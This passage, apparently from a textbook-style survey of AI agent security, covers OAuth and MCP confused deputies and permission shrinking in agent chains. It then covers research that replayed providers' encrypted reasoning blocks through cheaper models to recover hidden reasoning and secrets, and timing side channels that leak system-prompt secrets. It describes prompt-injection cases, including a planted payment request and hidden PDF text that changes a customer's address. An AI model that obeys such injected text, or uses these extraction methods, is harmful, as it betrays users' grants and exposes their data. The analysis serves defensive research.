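An assistant often reaches a company's data through several programs in a row. Each program receives only what the previous one passes on, so a limit the user set at the start can disappear before the request reaches the last service. Many of these chains use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connected the agents to GitHub and Azure DevOps in the cases already described. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, a fourfold increase within the year.

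### Access tokens

In MCP, the assistant's software contains a client, which connects to servers that offer tools. For servers on the web, the protocol uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service without handing over a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, sets out the exchange:

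1. The client sends a request. The server refuses it and indicates which authorization server can grant access.
2. The client opens that authorization server in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access.
3. The browser carries a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client trades the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

The token carries scopes, such as permission to read files. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide to the exchange describes a grant as "authority on loan, never authority transferred". But an ordinary token works for anyone who presents it, including someone who has stolen a copy.

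MCP makes authorization optional, and many operators leave it out. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one company had mistakenly exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

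### One consent for every client

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy that can arise when the user gives consent. Suppose an MCP server is a proxy that gives assistants access to another company's online calendar. Many client programs connect to the proxy, but it uses a single fixed client identity with the calendar company. When a user first approves the proxy, the calendar company's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser so that the user doesn't have to approve it again.

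The proxy also lets new client programs register themselves. An attacker can register one and have the proxy send its codes to an address the attacker controls. If the user follows a link from the attacker, the calendar company finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The attacker then receives a code, exchanges it for a token and can use the calendar as that user.

The user had consented to the proxy, but access should also have depended on the client. The proxy can fix this by keeping its own list of the clients each user has approved and asking the user before it contacts the calendar company. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The specification now requires this of every proxy that has a fixed identity and accepts self-registered clients. It has also deprecated self-registration, but proxies that still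 support it remain vulnerable without the fix.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and accepted self-registered clients, and 81 of them passed authority on to an outside service. At 114, anyone could register any return address, and 72 did not show that address on the consent page. Every server had at least one flaw. Some of the flaws are dangerous only in combination, and the researchers did not complete attacks on real users, so the results do not show that an attacker could take over accounts on all 119. The sample also excludes servers behind strict company access controls. Several vendors confirmed the reports, and nine flaws received entries in the public CVE register, but Zhou and colleagues do not say how many servers were repaired.

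### Why a server must not forward a token

Suppose an assistant holds a token for a company's document server, and the document server needs data from a payroll service. The server could most easily get it by forwarding the assistant's token to payroll, but MCP forbids this. Payroll might rely on a token check that the document server never made, and payroll's log could record the wrong party. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the tokens found there to access the others.

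Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client that requests a token must name the server it will use. An authorization server that supports this feature writes the name into the token as its audience. If aud(*t*) is the audience of token *t*, a server *S* may accept *t* only if

*S* ∈ aud(*t*)

To call payroll, the document server must get a second token from payroll's own authorization server. This is context binding, as in the diary application. A token that leaks from the document server does not work at payroll, but it still works at the document server until it expires, so the specification recommends short lifetimes.

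The July version of MCP also dropped protocol-level sessions. A server that needs to keep a shopping cart between requests now gives the client an identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary value in a tool call. Because the identifier is as easy to copy as a file name at Tymshare, the MCP guide forbids servers to treat it as proof of identity and recommends storing each cart under the user ID from the verified token.

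Audience binding limits where each token works but does not relate one token to another. The document server's token for payroll may grant more access than the assistant's token for the document server, and neither service could detect this by checking the token it receives. MCP also lets a client's permissions accumulate. When a client lacks a scope, it requests a new token that covers the scopes it requested before plus those it needs now. The authorization server can ask the user to approve the addition, but the older permissions may remain long after the step that needed them.

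### An invoice payment that the user never authorized

A hypothetical case in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* follows a limit as it disappears:

1. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that plans a task and assigns parts of it to other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
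4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only.
5. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service knows which agent called it, but cannot tell that an outsider's text led the orchestrator beyond the user's grant.

Let *C*₀ be the set of privileges that the user granted for this task, and let *D* be the finance sub-agent. Then

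(pay, account) ∉ *C*₀ and (pay, account) ∈ Priv(*D*)

The payment service checks only the second statement. Audience binding doesn't help, because the sub-agent's token is genuine and the payment service is the token's intended recipient. Per-call authorization might block a large payment or one to an unknown payee, but only a rule specific to this task would forbid every payment.

The sub-agent wrongly assumed that a request from another agent had proper approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the same pattern can defeat procedures that involve no AI. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission starts another agent that has it.

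### Naming the user at every step

OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 standard, lets a service trade the token it received for an on-behalf-of token, which names both the user and the program now acting. The payment service would then see that the finance agent was acting for this user and could check the user's permissions too. That check would stop the payment if the user had no right to make payments. Otherwise the payment could still go through, because identifying the user does not tell the payment service that this task was read-only.

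The new token can also list earlier actors, such as the orchestrator. But according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the standard lacks common rules for preserving and validating that list from one exchange to the next. An earlier version of the draft notes that prior actors "remain informational only". Prasad and colleagues propose six formats to fill this gap. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the relationship between user and agent across token types. Both proposals are drafts, so a company cannot assume that its partners' services support them.

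### Permissions that can only shrink

Another repair carries the limit itself along the chain. If *C*ᵢ is the set of privileges at step *i*, each hand-over must satisfy

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

In the invoice case, *C*₀ contains only permission to read invoices, so the orchestrator could not give the finance agent permission to pay. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the smaller permission it hands on. The verifier follows the signatures back from the last agent to the source, checks at every step that the permission did not grow and that nobody has revoked it, and rejects the whole chain if any step fails.

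Checking the chain only at the start of a task is not enough if the task runs for hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that a revocation must interrupt agents that are already running, and warns that sub-agents may continue after someone shuts down their supervisor.

A November 2026 experiment in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) shows how a chain can look intact when its limits have changed. In a mock system for medical reimbursements, a client's request passed through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. The insurer separately checked the signature on the current request and the evidence of authority from the start of the chain. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks.

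The successful attack took the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital and added permission to approve reimbursements. The path check confirmed that the right parties appeared in the right order, but did not compare their permissions. The test covered only that check, so it doesn't show that an outsider could have defeated the whole system.

In a further test, the hospital's agent was dishonest. It changed the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, produced new evidence for the larger amount and passed every check. This was possible because all the parties that created or verified the evidence shared one secret key. A valid code showed that some holder of the key had produced the evidence, but not that the amount was unchanged. Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the originator's own signature along the chain, or using tokens such as macaroons, where a holder can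 add restrictions but nobody can remove them. Their full set of checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time, so speed is unlikely to prevent their use.

Shrinking permissions at each handoff helps only if the first grant is small. If the user's login lets the orchestrator both read and pay invoices, the orchestrator can pass on the permission to pay without breaking the rule. People also tend to state a goal, such as "triage these tickets", and leave the software to work out which permissions it requires. Ordinary OAuth scopes can't express much of the detail needed to limit permissions to a task. A scope for sending e-mail, for example, does not specify the recipient or the task.

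### Proof that an action continues a request

The finance agent may also have a standing credential of its own, which it uses to pay invoices that staff have approved. If it uses that credential for the outsider's payment, the limits on the user's token have no effect. Gallo's Proof-of-Continuity is meant to close this gap. Each step *s*ᵢ₊₁ must come with proof that the previous step caused it, written PoR for "proof of relationship", and its permissions must not have grown:

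PoR(*s*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) and *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

If this holds at every step up to step *n*, then *C*ₙ ⊆ *C*₀, and a permission missing from the original request can't appear later. The finance agent may keep its own credential but may not use it to carry out someone else's request. *C*₀ includes actions that the user may not perform directly but may have someone else perform.

Gallo also proves that checking possession alone cannot solve the problem. Suppose the finance agent makes two identical payments with the same credential, one because staff approved it and the other because an outsider's text prompted it. A rule based only on the credential and the operation must allow both or refuse both. A system therefore has to give up one of three things: deciding requests without regard to their history, letting services hold authority of their own, or safety from confused deputies. Gallo gives up the first.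 Audience binding and single-use codes already do so to a small extent, since they make the decision depend on the circumstances of a credential's use.

The proof is convincing, but Gallo assumes that evidence of causation cannot be forged and leaves the hardest part, constructing that evidence, to others. In an agent, the causal link runs through a language model, whose output does not reliably identify the text that prompted an action. A misled agent could also present the outsider's payment as its own routine work and start a new chain under its own credential. Gallo acknowledges that the formal model does not govern when an agent may do this. The formal model also covers only chains without branches and relies on someone to translate one service's permissions into another's. If a company translates "process this invoice" at the inbox into "pay any amount" at the bank, the outsider's payment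 complies with the rule.

### A gap analysis of frameworks and standards

Current products provide little of this by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, a gap analysis dated 31 August, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and asked whether the rest of the system would still limit the damage. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

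They ran the real LangGraph framework with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed the July specification of MCP. The three frameworks had no built-in protection against any of the four threats. Audience binding gave MCP partial protection against stolen tokens, but MCP had no protection against the other three threats. The LangGraph result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, and here too the gaps are design choices rather than bugs.

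Dantuluri and Sundi also checked nine standards and related technologies against eight requirements and found that none met all eight. The table gives part of their assessment.

| Standard | Traces authority to a person | Permissions only shrink | Token works only for its holder | Decision made outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.1 | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| OAuth Token Exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
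| SPIFFE (identities for running programs) | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| MCP authorization | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

These ratings are the researchers' reading of the specifications, and some are uncertain. Their two assessments of MCP differ on three of the eight requirements: key rotation, revocation and audit records. In both assessments, MCP has no rule that makes permissions shrink when one agent passes them to another.

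Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines to show that the existing pieces can work together. At each hand-over, it issues a new token that is narrower in scope than the last, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker blocked all four threats. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared one credential.

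The size of that difference comes mostly from the test's design, in which the shared credential allowed everything and the sub-agents' tasks were tiny. The more useful finding is that the damage depended on the size of the task and did not grow with the size of the company's systems. The tests did not include a live model, and the broker's code is not public. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

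### A valid chain for an unwanted action

Even a perfect broker would allow an unwanted action that falls within the user's grant. Nik Kale, an engineer who contributes to standards for agent identity, gives an example in SC Media's *After the identity fix*. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's e-mail address and trigger a password reset. The user requested neither action, but every credential is valid and the chain of delegation is intact.

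The invoice payment exceeded a read-only grant, so shrinking permissions could stop it. But if Kale's user is a support worker whose session includes permission to change addresses, then (change, address) ∈ *C*₀ and the change passes the same test. Gallo's rule also allows the change, since it followed from the user's request and stayed within its permissions.

Some designs therefore attach the purpose of the task to the permission. The delegation token in *SentinelAgent* (2026) includes a description of the user's intent. Kale proposes that the software around the model record the user's request and the operation it calls for, and sign both. A tool would then refuse any other operation, so a session opened to summarise a PDF could not change an address. But someone or something has to work out which operations a request calls for, and a language model can make mistakes in doing so. The signature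 also doesn't stop an attack in which the user did ask for a change of address and the outsider's text supplies the wrong address, because the operation still matches.

Kale would also split important actions into a draft and a separate step that carries it out. The second step checks that the agent recently created a draft. A draft that an attacker caused the agent to create would also pass this check, so the safeguard depends heavily on human approval, which Kale leaves optional. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that an approval request show the exact operation, its values and the sources that influenced it. It also recommends reserving these requests for consequential actions, because people who see too many start to approve them mechanically.

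## How did encrypted reasoning make cheaper models into decryption oracles?

Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google carry encrypted reasoning blocks from one request to the next, as clients do with access tokens. These blocks hold text that a model wrote before it answered. In the first half of 2026, the providers' services would decrypt the blocks in conversations and accounts other than the ones they came from, and often for a different model. Researchers used this to recover the hidden text through the providers' cheaper models.

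### Why the client holds text it cannot read

Many recent models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text.

Providers hide reasoning mainly to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distil them without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

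Reasoning is especially useful to someone copying a model because it shows the steps as well as the result. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Xu Chao (许超) reports that in a test by Anthropic, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. OpenAI also found that exact reasoning was better training material than summaries, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

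A provider could hide the reasoning by keeping it on its own servers, but model APIs are often stateless, meaning the server keeps nothing between requests and the client resends the whole conversation each time. This matters most for agents, because every tool call interrupts their work. After the software runs the tool, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, and the server may no longer have it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains that some customers also have an agreement under which the company stores nothing after it returns a response. The provider therefore encrypts the reasoning, gives the ciphertext to the client and decrypts it when the client sends it back.

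No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, but outside tests pointed to authenticated encryption. Let *r* be the reasoning, *K* the provider's key and *a* some associated data, which the authentication tag covers but the cipher does not hide. The block is then

*c* = Enc(*K*, *r*, *a*)

and decryption returns *r* only if neither *c* nor *a* has changed. The client could therefore neither read the reasoning nor alter it. In the diary application, *a* was the user's name. In the reasoning blocks, it could include such things as the model's name and a version number, but apparently nothing that limited the block to one user or conversation.

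### Green's replays

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across the blocks while setting up an agent, when an error message about a signature in a "thinking" block caught his attention (*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, 2026). He altered the encrypted parts of blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the services always returned an error.

Green then sent blocks back unaltered but in the wrong place. The services accepted old blocks later in the same session, in other sessions and even in sessions under a different account. OpenAI's service also accepted blocks from other models, though he found the Claude models "fussy" about this.

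Green concluded that each provider was probably using one global key for all customers' reasoning. His tests don't prove this, because a provider could keep many keys and use a label in each block to select the right one. But they show that the services would decrypt one customer's block at another customer's request, which is just as bad for the first customer. Green also pointed out that a single key would also encrypt the reasoning of customers who had asked for nothing to be stored, and that the providers did not seem to change it often.

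A service might decrypt a block without the model using it, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the number appeared in its output when Green replayed the block under a different account, so the model had evidently read the block. When Green told the first model to keep a detail from the user, the later sessions mostly withheld it too. He suspected that someone could extract such details, but he couldn't show it.

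Green reported the replays to OpenAI and Anthropic, along with a separate test of what block lengths and response times reveal. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this reasonable given his evidence. He still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, although he could not say what harm this would prevent.

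### The weakest reader

An answer came in August. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, extended Green's tests to Google and to many more pairs of models. In early July, blocks from all three providers worked in other sessions and for other users. They also worked across models, to different degrees:

| Provider | Models that could use a block |
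|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every Claude model tested, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | The model that produced it and all three GPT-5.6 models |
| Google | Every Gemini model tested |

This compatibility was useful to customers. They could start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheaper one, and a provider could reroute a request without losing the reasoning so far. But it also meant that a block was only as safe as the least protected model that could read it. Let *R*(*b*) be the set of models that can read block *b*, and let *q*ₘ be the chance that an attacker can get model *m* to disclose what it reads. An attacker who may choose the model has a chance of at least

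max *q*ₘ, for all *m* ∈ *R*(*b*)

If a provider trains the model that produced a block to refuse, only that model's *q* falls. The providers had trained their most capable models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, not to reveal their reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, built for speed and low cost, often had weaker protection, and Panfilov and colleagues used them to recover the stronger models' reasoning without having to overcome those models' refusals.

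The cheaper models did not themselves hold a key. The provider's servers decrypted each block and put the text in the model's context window, so strictly speaking the oracle was the service as a whole. It was also a confused deputy by Gallo's definition. If *U* is the person who submits block *b* and *D* is the service, then

(decrypt, *b*) ∉ Priv(*U*) and (decrypt, *b*) ∈ Priv(*D*)

*U* chose the block but had no right to have its contents disclosed. This was true whether *U* was a stranger who had copied someone else's block or the customer whose own request had produced it, because the provider meant to keep the reasoning from both.

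Fable 5 was the exception in July. No other Claude model tested could use its blocks, so a weakness in Haiku did not expose them. This shows that a provider could separate its models without giving up stateless conversations.

### How accurate was the recovered text?

Panfilov and colleagues had no original to compare with the text they recovered, because the providers keep it secret. They compared lengths instead. Providers charge for reasoning by the token, so the service reports how many tokens of reasoning a model has produced. For each trace, the researchers calculated

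*ρ* = tokens in the recovered text / tokens of reasoning reported by the provider

The test used 120 competitive programming problems for each model. In a summary published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of recovered length to original length was 1.00 for all three providers, and that between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces came within 5% of the original length. The recovered texts were about five times as long as the summaries customers normally receive.

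These results make it unlikely that the cheaper models merely summarised the blocks or stopped early. But a language model may replace an unclear word with a plausible one, which could leave the length unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify every token, but the Snyk summary calls the recovery "verbatim", which a comparison of lengths cannot establish.

Better evidence comes from blocks that other people had published. From genuine user sessions, the researchers recovered 704 private details, such as names, addresses and passwords. Only 64 were entirely absent from the visible conversation, and the other 640 at least partly matched text that anyone could check. A model inventing its output would be unlikely to produce so many matches.

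The remaining errors matter more to an attacker who wants a password, which one wrong character makes useless, than to a distiller, who can work with an approximation. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers used a separate model to guess GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its answers and summaries. A small model trained on these guesses scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering the real reasoning would have cost only about $720 for 10,000 traces at Haiku 4.5's prices.

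### Secrets in published sessions

Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions so that others can reproduce the work or learn from it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these sessions from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The sessions still contained encrypted reasoning blocks, and the researchers decoded 315,320 of these blocks. They then used another model to search the decoded text for private information and reported finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. The credentials from genuine user sessions included 62 API keys (which give a program access to a service) and 33 passwords.

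Only 1,028 blocks, or 0.3%, contained a leak. But an average session had 47 blocks, and 328 sessions (4.9%) leaked at least one real item. The leaks were concentrated in a few sessions, which averaged about three leaking blocks each.

Some of the personal data was harmless because it came from benchmarks in which an agent books flights or fills in forms for an invented person. Most of the 704 details from genuine sessions already appeared, at least partly, in the visible conversation. Decoding the blocks added the most for the other 64, which could have come from the model's stored memory of the user or remained in a block after the user removed them from the visible text.

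Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause of leaks. When a user asked an agent to remove sensitive values before publication, the model reread the history and listed in its hidden reasoning the values to remove. The agent could then delete them from the visible text, but the user would publish the hidden list with the rest of the session.

The sample covers only sessions that people chose to publish. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets, since companies' agents work with customer records and production systems. This is plausible, but an attacker would first have to obtain those logs.

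### Sharing a session log

Because people cannot redact text they cannot read, Panfilov and colleagues advise removing all reasoning blocks before sharing a session in which the agent saw anything private. The visible conversation remains intact, but anyone who resumes the session must do so without the earlier reasoning. The same advice applies to logs in a company's shared folders and code repositories.

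A customer may also want to remove a secret from a conversation and then continue the conversation. Anthropic's documentation page *Preserved thinking* advises deleting every reasoning block after the secret first appears. The model may have repeated the secret in any of those blocks, so deleting only the message that contained it may not remove every copy.

The Snyk summary recommends treating any log already shared with its encrypted reasoning blocks as a disclosure of everything the model reasoned about. That means replacing any password or API key in the reasoning. Deleting the log does not remove copies that others have made, and the providers' later fixes can't undo earlier decoding.

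### Ways to restrict a block

Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw to the three providers, and to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before they published. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked on their services. The paper proposes several kinds of fix, each with a drawback.

The provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the client only a random identifier, so a published log would contain no ciphertext to decode. But the provider would have to store a lot of data and run a more complicated service, and it could no longer promise to keep nothing after each response. Anthropic already restricts that promise for some of its newest models. Its *Release notes* for November 2026 state that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 require 30 days of data retention unless the company expressly authorizes otherwise. Panfilov and colleagues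 say that server-side storage would rule out replay, but it would do so only if the server also checked who was sending the identifier. Otherwise a stranger could copy the identifier from a log and use it as they would have used the encrypted block.

The easiest fix is to bind each block to its user. The provider includes an account identifier in the associated data *a* and rejects any block sent back from a different account. This stops strangers from decoding blocks in published logs, and the server doesn't have to store anything. It doesn't stop customers from decoding blocks they obtained themselves, which is what a distiller does.

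Binding a block to its conversation is harder because customers have good reasons to change a conversation. They shorten old sessions to save money, try two continuations from the same point or switch to a cheaper model halfway through. If each block depended on the exact text of everything before it, all of these would make valid blocks fail. The paper therefore proposes a chain in which each block depends on the user, the session and the block before it. If *r*ₙ is the reasoning in block *n*, the next block's associated data includes

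*a*ₙ₊₁ = *H*(user ∥ session ∥ *H*(*r*ₙ ∥ *salt*₂) ∥ *salt*₁)

*H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint; ∥ joins pieces of text; and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. An attacker who has copied a single block can no longer use it alone. Someone who has the whole session can still replay it in order, as the researchers acknowledge, but stealing reasoning at scale becomes harder.

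When a customer shortens a session, some links of the chain disappear. The paper proposes that the provider keep a small fingerprint of the whole session and use it to check that the surviving blocks are genuine and in the right order. The provider then has to store a little data, which the stateless design avoided. The paper also lists a stricter property, that a service should never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because the client resends every earlier block with each new message.

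Binding a block to its model addresses the weakest-reader problem by removing the other models from *R*(*b*). However, when a customer switches models, the new model can't use the earlier reasoning and may have to repeat the work.

New rules for new blocks don't protect blocks that people have already published. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the old keys, which would make those blocks permanently unreadable. Retiring the keys would also prevent customers from resuming old sessions, so they suggest a transition period in which customers could prove that a session was theirs and have its blocks reissued.

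### What the providers changed

Anthropic has described its changes in the most detail. A support article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that changing the earlier part of a conversation had become a common technique for getting Claude to print its reasoning. The service now checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages are the same as when the model produced the block. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. The rules vary by model:

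| Claude model | Conversation check applies to | Block works only in its own or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. It says it made the account rule so that strangers can't use a leaked transcript to expose its reasoning, and so that distillers can't easily move their collected blocks to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

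Anthropic also restricts which models can read each other's blocks. For example, Opus 5.5 cannot read blocks from Fable 5.1. But according to the technical documentation, every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three families. This lets customers continue old conversations on new models, but it also keeps *R*(*b*) large for these older blocks, so their protection must depend more on other measures, such as each model's refusals.

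Developers may need to rewrite programs that shorten a conversation, insert reminders or change tools partway through, though Anthropic has introduced new functions to replace some of these edits. Dropping reasoning blocks keeps a request from failing, but the model then works without its earlier reasoning and may produce far more output, which the customer pays for. Leaving a conversation unchanged lets Anthropic reuse more of its stored processing, which makes responses faster and cheaper.

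Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Context binding is only one of the causes. Xu reports that Anthropic also uses classifiers to block extraction attempts, sets stricter limits for accounts that keep trying, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says turning this traffic away has cost it meaningful revenue.

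OpenAI chose a similar fix. If a customer edits an earlier message, its service drops the reasoning that followed, O’Shei reports. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of the OpenAI models that Panfilov and colleagues tested, so the problem persisted after their particular attack stopped working. Even a 0.2% success rate could matter to a distiller, because if it held outside the tests, a million attempts would yield about 2,000 successes, although a provider would probably notice and ban the accounts first.

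For Google, Panfilov and colleagues report only that the attacks no longer work. Their summary says that the providers largely solved the problem by validating blocks more strictly, for example by adding session information, but it does not describe each company's changes separately.

### A different kind of oracle

Panfilov and colleagues call the cheaper model a decryption oracle, and the service as a whole met all the conditions for one. But the attack had little in common with Vaudenay's, since the service rejected every altered block and the cipher was not broken. The text leaked because the cheaper model, which was authorized to read it, received a genuine block and repeated its contents.

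The closest precedent is Bob's reply to Eve, in which he quoted a correctly decrypted message to the wrong person. In both cases, one exchange can reveal a whole text. A padding oracle cannot do this, but it lets the attacker confirm every byte, while a language model's copy may contain mistakes the attacker cannot detect.

Authenticated encryption stops a padding oracle completely, but context binding cannot do the same for reasoning blocks. At best, binding reduces *R*(*b*) to the model that produced the block, working in the original conversation for the original customer. That model must still read the block, because the reasoning is sent back to influence its next response. Whether it also discloses the text depends on its *q*, and OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra suggests that *q* can be high even for a leading model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden"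 and warn users never to rely on it to keep anything confidential.

A provider can avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each response and sending none of it to the client. Several already offer this. The model then has to redo any reasoning it needs from earlier turns, which is a particular handicap in long tasks.

Providers could also stop hiding the reasoning. O'Shei argues that customers pay for these tokens and need to read them to notice when an agent is going wrong. Summaries are not always an adequate substitute. In one case described by Panfilov and colleagues, Opus 4.8 recognised a competition problem and wrote down the answer before attempting a solution, but the summary showed only a methodical calculation. Users who could read the full reasoning could also remove their own secrets from it. But open reasoning would give distillers what they now work hard to extract,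 and it could contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answers. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which competitors have less to gain from copying.

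## Can a model give away a secret that it refuses to state?

Binding an encrypted reasoning block to one customer stops strangers from replaying it, but it doesn't hide the block's length. In Green's separate test of block lengths and response times, the length was enough to reveal a secret that the model had refused to state and that did not appear in its visible answers.

Suppose a company puts a four-digit door code in the office assistant's standing instructions and tells it never to reveal the code. The code is then in the context window, so it can influence every token the assistant produces, even when the user asks about something else. Let *s* be the secret and *z* anything an outsider can observe about a reply, such as its wording, its length, the time it took or whether it was a refusal. The replies protect the secret completely only if

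P(*z* | *s*) is the same for every possible value of *s*

An assistant that refuses to state a secret code is still an oracle if the probabilities of its replies differ depending on the code. Someone who collects enough replies may then be able to work out the code. A filter that searches replies for the code can't establish whether the probabilities differ.

### Reasoning length and response time

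In the test described in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green put a one-byte secret in a model's instructions, with strict orders not to reveal it. In each trial, the amount of hidden reasoning depended on one bit of the secret, while the visible answer stayed the same. He ran ten trials for each of the eight bits.

The difference appeared in the size of the encrypted block and in the model's response time. Response time matters more in practice, because someone using an ordinary chat page can time the reply but never receives the block.

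Green used an extreme difference, which he called "absurd", so that the effect would be easy to see. His test therefore shows that the side channel exists, but not how well it would work against a real product. He extracted secrets that he had placed in an application's instructions. He could not extract the providers' own system prompts, because the models had none when he used them through the API, and he did not try the public chat sites. He reports no fix from OpenAI or Anthropic.

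Encryption hides the contents of the reasoning but not how long it takes, so better encryption would not help. Giving every reply the same timing would hide the duration, as it did for padding errors, but every reply would then be as slow as the slowest one. Green suggests that models may need to check a request against a policy before they reason about a secret, though he notes that this check often requires reasoning too.

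Users who can read a model's reasoning may not need a side channel. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four model families with protected records about other people. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on reduced leaks in the answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked something in the answer or the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

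### Bits per query

Information theory measures such leaks in bits. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer provides one bit if both answers are equally likely beforehand. A secret with *K* equally likely values holds log₂ *K* bits, so a random four-digit code holds log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Fourteen perfectly reliable answers are enough to identify any four-digit code, because they can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 codes, while 13 can distinguish only 8,192.

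Side channels usually give less reliable answers. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability *e*, it provides

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

bits. Dividing 13.3 by this amount gives a rough minimum for the number of answers needed to identify the code reliably:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Bits per answer | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 25 |
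| 25% | 0.19 | about 70 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 460 |

An attacker learns nothing from yes-or-no answers that are wrong half the time. Answers that are wrong 90% of the time are as useful as answers that are right 90% of the time, because the attacker can reverse them.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a general lower bound on the number of queries. Let *T* be the secret, *Z* what the attacker observes from one query, and *I*(*Z*;*T*) the average number of bits that *Z* reveals about *T*. An attacker who accepts a probability *ε* of failure needs at least

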